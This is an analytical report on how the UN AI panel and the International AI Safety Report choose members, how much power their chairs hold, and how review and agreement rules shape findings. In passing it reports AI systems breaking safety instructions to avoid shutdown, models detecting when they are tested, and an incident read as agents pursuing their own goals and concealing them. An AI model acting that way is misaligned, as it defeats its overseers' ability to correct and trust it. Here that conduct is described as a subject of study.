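| 19 | 11.9% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 12.6% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| 21 | 13.2% | 25% | 1.8% |
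| 30 | 18.8% | 25% | 6.3% |

Replacing one sceptic with one concerned member always raises the mean by about 0.6 percentage points. Most replacements leave the median unchanged, but it jumps from 0.1% to 25% when the number of concerned members rises from 19 to 21. In a divided panel, the last two appointments could therefore decide the headline estimate without anyone changing their mind or learning anything new.

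A larger panel reduces the risk of an unrepresentative draw. If the whole field were evenly divided between estimates of 25% and 0.1%, and the organisers drew 40 names at random, the mean would typically be within about two percentage points of 12.6%, or within one point if they drew 160. The median of the 40 would be 25% in about 44% of draws and 0.1% in another 44%.

A larger panel does not correct for a biased recruitment pool. If the organisers recruited through a network in which three-quarters of people were concerned, the panel's mean would average about 18.8%, whether they appointed 40 people or 160.

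A written conclusion can hide the effect of who was chosen. "Expert opinion varies greatly" would be true of both the panel with 10 concerned members and the panel with 30. Such a sentence depends less on the choice of members than a single number does, but it is also less useful to a minister. The choice can still affect which opinion comes first in the paragraph and how much evidence the writers include for each side.

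### How each selection route can slant a panel

Governments tend to nominate people their ministries already know and trust. This favours officials and established advisers over critics of national policy, as the large share of public employees on the Expert Advisory Panel suggests. Nominees may also share their government's hopes for AI. Ireland's representative dissented from the 2024 interim report, objecting that its tone was "excessively negative". One dissent is weak evidence, but a government that wants to attract AI investment has an obvious reason to prefer a more positive report.

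An open call reaches people outside official circles, but they still have to hear about it, have time for unpaid or poorly paid work, and think the panel is worth joining. That last condition may exclude people who consider the exercise misguided. When many people apply, those who screen the applications largely decide who joins. The United Nations rejected more than 98% of applicants to its panel, so its screening criteria probably shaped the membership more than the open call did.

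A chair who recruits the writers can appoint opponents and look for a missing speciality. But he will know his own network best, and he may misjudge what a balanced team looks like. In the tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. A chair who made the same mistake could appoint a team more concerned than the field and sincerely think it representative. A sceptical chair with sceptical colleagues could easily underestimate the field's concern.

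Self-selection affects all of these routes, because anyone can decline, but it is strongest in surveys. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers are concerned about catastrophic risk, and 20% of them answer an emailed survey, compared with 5% of the other 700. That gives 60 replies from concerned researchers and 35 from the rest. The response rate is 9.5%, close to Field's, and 63% of respondents are concerned, compared with 30% of the 1,000 researchers.

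Panels could make such slants easier to see by asking members for private estimates before work begins and publishing the spread without names. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, notes that congressional hearings and policy workshops rely on implicit forecasts, but that participants rarely state the beliefs they start from. Neither AI panel has published its members' starting estimates, so outsiders have to rely on job titles to judge any slant.

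### Who sits on the UN panel and who writes the safety report?

The table classifies people by main employer, using the United Nations' *Panel Members* page and the contributor list in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The column for the report covers its 33 writers but not the Chair. A few small research groups are hard to classify, so the totals could shift by one or two.

| Main employer | UN AI panel | *International AI Safety Report* writers |
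|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 26 | 18 |
| Think tank, non-profit, safety organisation or media | 2 | 12 |
| Company | 7 | 0 |
| Public research body or agency | 3 | 1 |
| Independent or not stated | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 33 |

The writers include many more people from organisations that study AI policy or safety, such as SaferAI, Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. These people usually know the safety literature well and, if Field's small sample is any guide, are probably more concerned about catastrophic risk than a typical machine-learning researcher. The UN panel has more academic computer scientists, whose opinions in Field's survey were closer to the middle of the scale.

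About 32 of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly in computer science, AI or data science. The other eight are two physicists, a physician, an economist who now develops AI products, a philosopher, a journalist, a specialist in AI governance and an expert on children's rights online. Only two of the 40 members' profiles mention AI safety or alignment, and none mentions biosecurity or labour economics, although the panel's first report covers biological misuse and the economy. However, the profiles are too short to show reliably what each member knows. Bengio's, for example, does not mention safety.

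The safety report lists its contributors by institution and does not state their disciplines. Several of its Senior Advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, come from outside computer science, but they review the report rather than write it.

The UN panel is more diverse by nationality than by place of work. Only two members are American, but eight hold posts at universities in the United States. The members from Burkina Faso, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal are all professors in Europe or North America. Many of them still have ties to their countries of origin. For instance, Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. Even so, members from 37 countries may bring far fewer than 37 independent perspectives on the research.

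The safety report's writing team has a narrower geographical range. Its writers' institutions appear to be in Europe or North America, except for Concordia AI, which is in Beijing. A team like this could easily miss evidence about how people use AI elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues estimate that adoption remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Someone who lives there might be better able to judge which risks matter at that level of use.

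### Technical expertise and political legitimacy

Some people want a panel of the strongest available specialists. They argue that AI is difficult and changes quickly, so members with only a general knowledge of it are likely to make errors. Others want the panel to represent the world's regions and governments, arguing that an accurate report is useless if governments ignore it. In July 2024, before governments had agreed to create the UN panel, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how to reconcile these aims.

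Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) drew on that workshop in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* to argue that one organisation cannot do everything governments want. Including more countries makes the findings more acceptable, but slows the work and widens the subject. A narrow report on advanced AI would frustrate countries that are more worried about missing out on the technology, while others, such as the United Kingdom, might worry that a broad report would dilute the discussion of risk.

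Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved so that they would accept the results. A separate body would continue the yearly report on advanced AI, with independent academics in editorial control. The proposal compared three possible hosts for the yearly report on competence, independence, global inclusiveness and resistance to political disputes. The network of government AI safety institutes rated weak on inclusiveness. The International Science Council, an association of scientific bodies, rated strong on inclusiveness, but its competence was uncertain. Only the OECD rated strong on competence, and its other ratings were mixed.

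Pouget and colleagues also warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the discussion of AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. A year later, the General Assembly created a similar panel, with a broad subject and independent members who do not need governments to approve their text.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) describes the negotiations from the perspective of Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc had pushed for governments to have a greater role in nominating the panel's experts and to give the panel some administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel through which governments could influence the panel.

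Oweke argues that such panels need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Too much government involvement can damage a panel's credibility, but if governments are not involved at all, the findings may seem irrelevant to them. He cites climate change and biodiversity as areas where a good balance has made collective action possible. These examples give his argument some support, but they cannot show how much of the success came from the panels' membership. The United States also voted against the UN panel even though two Americans were on the list, which shows the limits of representation.

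With so many applicants, the UN could probably find competent people from every region, so expertise and representation conflict less than this debate suggests. The harder trade-off is between different kinds of competence. If most of the places go to computer scientists from different countries, the panel will look representative but have few people who can judge a claim about pathogens or wages. Appointing a virologist from Kenya or a labour economist from Brazil would broaden both its expertise and its regional representation.

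Regional balance can make a panel's report more accurate as well as more acceptable, though people debating it tend to overlook the gain in accuracy. Someone who knows how people in Lagos use AI may recognise that a finding from California does not apply there. Regional balance adds much less on a question such as whether a model can copy itself to another server, because the answer is the same everywhere.

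### Should company researchers be members?

The argument for appointing AI company researchers to a panel is that they know things other people don't. Pouget and colleagues point out that much of the most recent data on what advanced systems can do belongs to the companies that build them. A researcher at one of these companies can tell the rest of the panel that a published test is out of date, even if she can't share the new results.

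One objection to appointing experts from technology companies is that their employers have a stake in the conclusions. According to Oweke, governments disagreed about how independent the UN panel should be from governments, but widely agreed that it should be protected from large technology companies. He therefore questions the presence of four members whose main jobs are at American technology companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce), and notes that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

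There is little evidence that company researchers differ much from academics in their average opinions. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, with averages of 3.57 and 3.27. But the industry figures appear to come from only 14 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The greater danger is a conflict of interest over a particular finding. When the UN panel examined the incident at OpenAI in September 2026, its members included employees of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and of two competitors, Google DeepMind and Meta. A member in that position could be too lenient or too harsh, and readers would have reason to doubt her judgment even if she were fair.

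Excluding company employees would not remove commercial influence. At least three of the UN panel's university members say in their profiles that they helped to found a company, and Oweke notes that industry pays for much AI research. Members could instead declare their interests for each chapter and stay out of the drafting when a finding directly affects a company that pays them.

Panels can also get information from companies without giving them a seat. The *International AI Safety Report* does this by asking AI developers to comment on drafts. Pouget and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary, possibly a government AI safety institute, that would collect confidential data from companies and remove sensitive details before passing it to the panel. Every member would then see the same evidence. A company researcher on the panel, by contrast, can usually speak only about her own employer's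 systems, and only as far as her contract allows. The arrangement would work only if companies supplied complete and accurate data, which might require a legal duty to report.

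## What power do chairs and co-chairs have over a report?

A chair may have five powers that ordinary members lack: recruiting the writers, setting the outline, running the meetings, settling disputed comments and speaking for the report in public. Yoshua Bengio has all five as Chair of the *International AI Safety Report* but far fewer as a co-chair of the UN AI panel.

| Power | Chair of the *International AI Safety Report* | Co-chairs of the UN AI panel |
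|---|---|---|
| Recruiting writers | Appoints them | None, because the General Assembly appoints all 40 members |
| Setting the outline | Decides the scope | Share the decision with the other members |
| Running meetings | Presides over the Expert Advisory Panel | No published rules, and volunteers coordinate the working groups |
| Settling disputes | Makes the final decision | No stated power to overrule anyone |
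| Speaking in public | Presents the report, though the rules do not mention this | Brief the General Assembly and present the report to the press |

Apart from those briefings, the UN General Assembly gave the co-chairs no tasks of their own. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio told governments on 19 June 2026 that the panel's members helped design the report's structure, chose seven subjects for working groups, and ranked the groups they wanted to join. He said everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and that a volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the content.

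At a retreat in Madrid in April, the members also set up a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. It met weekly, and any member could attend. Most members already had two or three meetings a week, so those with more spare time probably had more influence over the wording.

This account comes from a co-chair, who has some reason to make the process sound collegial. Mila, Bengio's institute, writes that he "led the effort" alongside Maria Ressa. The two descriptions are compatible, since people can lead a group without a formal veto. Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, according to the United Nations transcript of the launch. They had so little time to consider alternatives that a proposal from a respected co-chair could easily have had extra influence.

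### Experiments on forceful leaders

In the 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for his argument that close-knit groups with a forceful leader may rush to agreement and stop looking for alternatives. Flowers (1977), in *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis*, tested the idea by giving small teams a school staffing problem. Some leaders announced their preferred solution at the start, while others held back and asked for everyone's opinion. Teams with the more open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether team members already knew one another made no clear difference.

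*A Partial Test of Janis' Groupthink Model* (Leana, 1985) also found that groups of students with directive leaders discussed fewer alternatives. They were more willing to accept the leader's solution if they heard it early. Contrary to Janis's theory, members of less cohesive groups withheld more information than members of cohesive ones. A panel of 40 people who had mostly never worked together may therefore be prone to withholding information.

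Both experiments measured the discussion, so they do not show that groups with open leaders reach more accurate conclusions. Panel members also have reputations and months to object in writing, which should make them harder to lead than students. But an AI panel chair who has already published his views can't withhold them as the open leaders did. Everyone at the UN panel's first meeting could have known Bengio's views on AI risk before he spoke.

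In *Majority Rule, Consensus Building, and the Power of the Chairman*, Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea (2004) estimated how much influence Arthur Burns had over the committee that sets American interest rates when he chaired it in the 1970s. They used records of the rate each member favoured to estimate how closely the committee's decisions followed Burns's preference and those of the other members. Burns's preference had a weight of roughly 40% to 50%, compared with about 8% if all 12 voting members had had equal influence.

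Suppose the chairman wants a rate of 6% and the other 11 members want 5%. With a weight of 45%, he moves the decision to 5.45%, compared with 5.08% if all 12 members had equal weight.

An estimate like this may partly reflect a chairman's skill at judging what his colleagues will accept. It also comes from one man on one committee, which repeatedly chose a single number and whose large staff reported to him. An AI report contains hundreds of statements, which can't be averaged as numbers can. The 40% to 50% estimate therefore does not carry over to either AI panel, but it does show that a chairman with one vote in 12 can have far more than a twelfth of the influence. Bengio has more formal power over the *International AI Safety Report* than Burns had over his committee's decisions, and the UN co-chairs have less.

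### What Bengio and Ressa had already argued

Bengio was already a prominent campaigner on AI risk when the British government made him Chair in November 2023, so it knew his views. In March of that year he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, and in May he told a newspaper that the companies' competitive strategy was "unhealthy" (Fortune, 2023). He also signed the one-sentence statement, quoted by Dawn, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

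Bengio kept campaigning while he held that post. When the first full report came out in 2025, he called for heavier international regulation, according to The Sun (Malaysia), although the report makes no recommendations. That October he joined more than 700 public figures in calling for an end to developing smarter-than-human AI (RTHK, *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race*, 2025). In December he named three new kinds of catastrophic risk in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025): destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to AI systems.

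Ressa is a journalist who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. For a decade she has argued that people who cannot agree on facts cannot sustain a democracy. She describes the software that decides what people see on social media as the first generation of AI, and says it spread lies faster than facts. She calls the present situation an "information Armageddon" in an interview that allAfrica reprinted as *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*.

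Bengio and Ressa came to their concerns in different ways, but both signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on limits for AI before it is too late to intervene. In the call's press release, Bengio emphasises increasingly autonomous systems, while Ressa warns of epistemic chaos, a breakdown in people's ability to tell what is true.

### The launch statements and the executive summary

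On 1 July 2026, the co-chairs commented on the UN panel's first report at a press conference, in a press release by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), and in a joint message, which Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* quotes. The table compares their statements with the report's executive summary.

| Subject | Executive summary | Co-chairs |
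|---|---|---|
| Pace | Progress is "rapid, and in some areas accelerating" | Ressa: the pace "is accelerating" |
| Control | Nobody has scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions | Ressa: no expert can promise that the most advanced systems will do so |
| Catastrophe | Weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Bengio: science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm |
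| Power | Concentration "could enable authoritarian capture" | Joint message: capability "is becoming concentration of political power" |
| Overall risk | The risks are "considerable" and the potential benefits "enormous" | Ressa: risks to societies, security and "our species" are "too high" |

The statements about control match the text closely. Bengio's sentence on catastrophe goes slightly further than the summary, which notes only a lack of guarantees that AI agents will obey instructions. An agent can disobey without causing a catastrophe. Both co-chairs also left out a qualification about the pace of progress. Bengio told reporters that progress was accelerating "across domains", while the summary limits this to some areas.

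Ressa's quotation in the press release goes well beyond the executive summary, which never mentions human extinction or a threat to the species. Her phrase "too high" also judges how much risk is acceptable, which the panel avoids doing. She added that humanity "will fail" to realise AI's promised gains on its present course. The summary makes the weaker claim that the gains depend on investment and good governance, and it lists some that people already enjoy, such as earlier detection of breast cancer.

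The strongest language is in the joint message, where Bengio and Ressa describe AI as "becoming a weapon and a tool of domination" and claim that the world "grossly underestimated" the risks. The summary discusses criminal misuse and countries' dependence on foreign systems but makes neither claim. The word "weapon" is especially awkward because governments excluded military AI from the panel's work.

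At the press conference, Bengio also described a scenario in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. He said some people in the companies expect this within 18 months to two years. The executive summary mentions that AI is useful for developing AI but does not describe this cycle. Bengio called it one plausible scenario and himself "agnostic" about it, while also describing his role as raising a warning. Even with these hedges, his statement gave the scenario more prominence than it has in the summary.

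Ressa gave reporters three headlines: "pace is not slowing, the power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed". All three are about risk, but the substantive findings in the executive summary begin with capabilities, benefits and adoption.

### A floor, or a middle?

Ressa also told the press that the report is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She reasoned that 40 scientists who must agree will move towards the centre, so the report contains only what they all accept. Readers who believe this will treat every warning in the report as an understatement.

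But the need for agreement can remove reassuring claims as well as alarming ones. Suppose ten members think a risk is severe, 20 think it moderate and ten think it small. A text that calls the risk moderate understates the first group's concern and overstates the last group's. It would be a minimum only if it expressed no more concern than the least worried members felt. The panel also claims only "broad consensus", so Ressa's "minimum we all agree on" overstates how much the members agreed. Her claim could still be true of particular findings, if members privately thought them too weak. The panel could test this by publishing members' anonymous ratings of each finding.

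### Speaking in two capacities

Both co-chairs told reporters that the panel does not recommend policies. Bengio argued that recommendations would politicise its work, because people distort the facts when they mix them with what they want. He also acknowledged that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the panel. Ressa tried to keep the roles separate by saying she was "speaking not as a panel chair" when she urged journalists to inform citizens if governments fail to act.

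The boundary between presenting evidence and making recommendations was hard to keep under questioning. When a reporter from Rappler asked how to improve the evidence, Ressa said it would help to have access to AI systems for independent evaluators, common standards for reporting environmental effects, and the ability to measure AI's effects in more countries. Bengio remarked that the reporter was asking for a recommendation, then talked about the need for more investment in independent research. Most scientists would probably agree with these mild suggestions about research, but a government that disliked them could fairly call them recommendations.

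Bengio went much further on 23 September in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He called for governments to license the most advanced AI, require liability insurance and make developers show independent experts that a system is safe before training it. The published speech does not mention the panel, and he did not claim to speak for it. But he gave the speech two days after the panel released its brief on the OpenAI incident, so many listeners would have connected the two.

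Governments benefit from hearing the opinion of a leading scientist like Bengio, and a statement can go beyond a panel's text and still be correct. But readers may not know which claims have the support of 40 people. For example, The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes two passages from the report and at least eight remarks by the co-chairs, under a headline that attributes the warning to the UN. An official who reads only the news will mostly learn what the two co-chairs think.

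### Did the chairs' interests shape the text?

Some features of the UN report resemble its co-chairs' earlier work. One of its eight headings on the evidence is "Artificial intelligence can erode the shared reality", and Ressa often uses the phrase "shared reality". The executive summary also mentions information integrity, her favourite subject, and all three of the catastrophic risks that Bengio named in December 2025. It does not include his phrase "intelligence gives power", which he used at Davos in January (Business Today, 2026) and repeated at the launch.

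The mandate explains many of the same choices. In August 2025, before anyone knew who the co-chairs would be, governments listed subjects for the Global Dialogue, which the panel's report would inform. The subjects included safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, human oversight, gaps in countries' capacity, and AI's social, economic, cultural and linguistic effects. A panel with different leaders would probably have covered most of them.

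Bengio's roles in the two reports provide a rough test of a chair's influence. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, over which he had final authority, left out bias, privacy and environmental damage, while the UN report covered all three. His interests were the same in both cases, so the difference most likely came from the mandates and the other contributors.

Some of those contributors have strong interests of their own. Sonia Livingstone is an expert on children's rights online, and Aleksandra Korolova studies AI's effects on society, according to United Nations profiles of the panel's members. Ressa credited other women on the panel with the section on human rights and democracy. The evidence also influenced which subjects the panel covered. Laboratory tests had already shown AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and even a panel led by sceptics would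 have found it hard to ignore those results.

Even a close match between the co-chairs' views and the text would not show that they shaped it, since the members who elected Bengio and Ressa may have chosen them for concerns the members already shared. On the present evidence, the co-chairs clearly influenced how the public heard about the UN report. They may have influenced some of its phrasing, but they probably had little effect on its list of subjects. To be more confident, outsiders would need to see the drafts and who proposed each change.

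This argument does not rule out the same bias in Bengio's other report, because his powers there could let his interests influence the text directly. He has no obvious commercial motive, but he does have a professional interest in one of the possible solutions, as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI designed to be safe. That is a reason to check how a report treats such approaches.

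### When governments replaced a climate chair

Governments once replaced the chair of a body similar to the UN panel, partly for political reasons. The case is useful because nobody can rerun the UN panel with different co-chairs. Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist at the World Bank, had chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change since 1997 and had spoken forcefully about the need to act. In early 2001, an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have him replaced.

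The American government later backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist who ran an energy research institute. Many developing countries also wanted a chair from the developing world. In April 2002, Pachauri won by 76 votes to 49. Al Gore, the former vice-president, derided him as the "let's drag our feet" candidate.

The panel's next major report was firmer than the last. In 2001, under Watson, the panel had judged that greenhouse gases were "likely" (a probability of at least 66%) to have caused most of the previous 50 years' warming. In 2007, under Pachauri, it judged this "very likely" (more than 90%). It also raised the lower end of its range for warming if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5°C to 2°C. Pachauri himself became an outspoken advocate of cutting emissions, so replacing Watson did not give the panel a quieter chair.

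This does not prove that chairs are unimportant, because the scientists had six more years of evidence, the working group that wrote these findings had new leaders and many new authors, and the 2007 report might have been firmer still under Watson. But the chair of the climate panel does not write the chapters or decide their wording, and governments have to approve the summaries, so replacing the chair is an unreliable way to change the conclusions. The same is true of the UN AI panel, although it does not need government approval. A government that wanted a different *International AI Safety Report* would have more to gain from replacing its Chair.

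### What a pair of co-chairs can balance

Requiring one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country stops a single region from controlling the agenda and gives governments in both groups a co-chair they may find easier to approach. The requirement can also bring in useful knowledge. Ressa, for example, has seen how online falsehoods affect politics in the Philippines, and at the launch she answered a question about unequal access to AI as someone "from the Global South".

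However, a country label is a rough guide to someone's perspective. The UN lists Ressa under the Philippines, but she is a citizen of both the Philippines and the United States and a professor at Columbia University in New York. Someone else from a developing country might have cared more about cheap access to AI than about disinformation.

The rule also does not balance opinions about risk. Bengio and Ressa differ in nationality, gender and profession, but both had publicly called for urgent limits on AI. In principle, two chairs can restrain each other, because either can object to a sentence before they both sign it. But in July the most alarming language appeared in their joint message, which suggests that neither had much reason to object.

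Members who want that kind of balance would have to elect one co-chair who doubts the gravest risks and one who fears them. The two would probably take longer to agree on a launch statement, and it would be duller. Members could also fill the three optional vice-chair posts with people whose opinions differ from the co-chairs', and let those vice-chairs speak at the launch. The resolution asks the panel to consider geography and gender when it fills those posts, but does not mention opinions or disciplines.

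## How do consultation, review and the rule for agreement change the text?

The findings of the UN report went through several stages before the co-chairs presented them. Writers decide which evidence to include, reviewers may comment on a draft, and members then agree on the final wording. A claim can disappear, weaken or grow stronger at each stage, and again when someone presents it to the press.

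For example, the claim about how quickly AI agents are improving appears in Bengio and colleagues' section on loss of control and in the United Nations panel's executive summary. Bengio repeated it at the launch, according to the United Nations transcript.

| Where the claim appears | Wording |
|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | The time over which agents can work alone has "doubled on average every seven months since 2019" |
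| UN executive summary, July 2026 | One study found that "the length of certain software tasks" has been doubling every four to seven months |
| Next sentence of the same summary | If this continues, agents will soon do work that takes programmers "days or weeks" |
| Bengio at the launch | Technical progress has been "doubling every few months according to some metrics" |

The UN summary attributes the figure to a single study and limits it to certain software tasks. At the launch, the study became "some metrics" and the software tasks became "technical progress", which is a much broader claim. Bengio also told reporters that progress could stall as soon as the next month, so he did acknowledge the uncertainty. But none of the four versions states how often a system must succeed at a task before it counts as one the system can do. An agent that finishes a week's work half the time is far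 less useful, and probably less dangerous, than one that nearly always finishes it.

### Which evidence gets in?

For their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published before December 2025. Ressa said the UN panel's figures run to May 2026. Neither report could therefore cover the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and someone who reads the February report in October is relying on evidence at least ten months old. The UN panel can fill such gaps with thematic briefs, although the Council on Foreign Relations says these get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

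A single cut-off date also affects some subjects more than others. A company can publish a test score on the day it releases a model, but Bengio told reporters that studies of AI's effects on jobs take a year or two. A report that uses the same cut-off for both will therefore compare this year's AI systems with older labour-market data. Some of the contrast between rapid progress and small effects on employment may be due to this delay.

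Waiting for peer review would make both kinds of evidence even older. The rules for the first *International AI Safety Report* therefore allowed high-quality work that had not been peer reviewed, including preprints and reports by AI companies. In the 2026 edition, many citations carry an asterisk, apparently to mark work from companies. The edition cites five sources for its finding that leading models are starting to recognise when someone is testing them. Two of these are also its references for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, so they were presumably written by the models' developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. The next sentence, on how little researchers know about the causes, cites only the Anthropic source.

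A company has a reason to play down the dangers of its products, so its report that its own model behaved deceptively is fairly credible. But the company can also use the report to advertise how advanced the model is, and it chose which tests to run and publish. If writers excluded all such evidence, they would know much less about the newest systems. Labelling it in the references is an easy compromise, though this only helps people who read them.

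### What can reviewers change?

For the *International AI Safety Report*, the writers adopt reviewers' comments "where appropriate", so they judge the objections to their own work. Their description of the process does not mention publishing the comments or the replies. A reader who finds a caveat in a passage about company safeguards can't tell whether a company asked for it.

Reviewers who want a weaker claim probably have an advantage. Suppose the draft states that safeguards fail against determined attackers. A company objects that its latest safeguards have held, while a civil-society group wants the sentence to mention how much harm the failures cause. The writers can satisfy the company by adding the word "often", but they need new evidence to satisfy the civil-society group. Over several rounds, a text could become more cautious simply because adding a qualifier is easier than finding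 evidence.

Even a long review leaves inconsistencies. The 2026 edition's executive summary describes loss of control as having "no clear path to regaining control". The section on the subject instead requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An incident with a clear but extremely costly path to regaining control would meet the second definition but not the first.

The UN panel had less time for outside review, and its report has some slips that a fresh reader might have caught. The chart of test scores has two titles, one ending in April 2026 and the other in May. The members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

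These slips are harmless, but outside readers also objected to the definition of AI, which affects the whole report. The panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares this with official definitions going back to 2019 and argues that each revision further obscured the role of designers and developers. He notes that the report blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions", which fits badly with a definition that mentions no designers. Salvaggio's title overstates the problem, because the report also describes how private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. The omission could still matter, because officials often copy definitions into laws without the surrounding chapters.

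Publishing drafts is one way to catch such problems earlier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that working groups release preliminary drafts of their reports, then final versions after consulting a central committee of experts. The UN panel has done something similar on a larger scale by publishing a preliminary report, with a first comprehensive report due in 2027 (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). If the members explain which findings they changed and why, readers can see what the consultation achieved.

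### Four rules for agreement

After review, the panel needs an agreement rule, which determines how much support a statement needs and what happens to dissent. Suppose 26 of a panel's 40 members think a risk is serious and 14 think it is minor. The table shows what each of four common rules might produce.

| Rule | Possible sentence | Effect on the 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | "The risk could be serious in some circumstances." | They can block anything stronger |
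| Broad consensus | "The risk is serious," or something vaguer, depending on the threshold | A general disclaimer covers them, but readers do not learn how many disagreed |
| Majority with recorded dissent | "Most members (26 of 40) judge the risk serious." | Their number and reasons appear beside the finding |
| Chair's decision | Whichever view the chair finds better supported | They may win or disappear, depending on the chair |

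Unanimity becomes harder to reach as a panel grows. If each member has an independent 5% chance of rejecting a sentence, a panel of 10 will accept it unanimously 60% of the time and a panel of 40 only 13%. The sentences that everyone accepts will tend to be either well established or too vague to reject. A large panel that insists on unanimity may therefore publish less than a small one, even if its members know more.

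The UN panel avoids this problem with its "broad consensus" and its disclaimer that no member is expected to endorse every point. Some such disclaimer is unavoidable, because in a report with 200 findings, a member with a 1% chance of rejecting each one would have only a 13% chance of accepting them all.

But the disclaimer doesn't show how the objections are distributed. With 40 members, those assumptions produce about 80 objections. If these were spread evenly, there would be fewer than one for every two findings, and nobody would need to worry about them. But if they all concerned the same eight findings, ten members, a quarter of the panel, would reject each one. The disclaimer would be true in both cases, but in the second a minister should trust those eight findings much less.

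### How the AI reports describe disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report* gives its Chair the final decision, but it describes disagreement over loss of control openly. The January 2025 edition divided experts into three groups: those who considered loss of control implausible, those who considered it likely, and those who gave it a modest probability but thought it severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition has only two groups, with some experts finding such scenarios implausible and others finding them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". The second group includes both experts who think loss of control is more likely than not and those who give it a few per cent, so the newer wording makes the range of opinion look narrower.

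The 2026 edition cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are implausible, so readers can follow up both sides. Neither these numbers nor the words "some" and "others" show how many experts hold each view.

The executive summary does not mention that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Its paragraph on the subject explains that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving. The summary does describe a dispute among economists over jobs. An official who reads nothing else could conclude that AI's effect on employment is more controversial than whether people might lose control of it.

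Contributors don't have to agree with the whole report, either. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the Chair. The introduction does name one belief shared by all contributors, that the world needs constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI.

The UN panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements, but its executive summary never mentions a disagreement among experts. At the launch, Ressa presented agreement as an achievement, saying that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". She also said that the most contested findings needed the most negotiation. Readers would benefit from knowing which findings those were.

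The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September brief on the Hugging Face incident offers two interpretations, according to the panel's press release. In the first, people neglected basic cybersecurity and safeguards had not kept pace with capabilities. In the second, which the release calls "more insidious and grave", current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Both may be true, but they call for different remedies. The release attributes the brief's findings to the whole panel and does not mention whether any members thought the first interpretation was enough to explain the incident.

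### Voting one at a time or all at once

Panels that vote also have to decide whether members can see one another's votes before casting their own. The US Food and Drug Administration asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members used to vote one after another, but in 2007 the agency began moving them to simultaneous voting, partly to stop early votes from influencing later ones.

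A simplified model shows why the order can matter. Suppose each of a committee's 11 members has an independent 70% chance of privately reaching the right answer. If they vote simultaneously, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

Suppose the panel members vote in turn, and each trusts a colleague's judgement as much as her own. The first member votes for what she believes. The second does the same, because even if he disagrees with her, it is one opinion against one. But if the first two agree, a third member who disagrees is outnumbered two to one, so she may reasonably conclude that she is mistaken. The fourth member knows that the third would have voted that way regardless, so he follows the first two for the same reason, as does everyone after him.

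In this model the majority is right 84% of the time, so the error rate doubles. The committee also looks much more confident than it should, because it votes unanimously 58% of the time and about one in six of those votes is wrong. With simultaneous voting, a unanimous vote would occur about 2% of the time and would almost never be wrong.

The effect is weaker on real panels than in the model, because members discuss the evidence before they vote and some enjoy disagreeing. The model is still relevant to the AI panels, because members who comment on a shared draft can see which positions their colleagues have already taken.

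### Should a panel aim for consensus?

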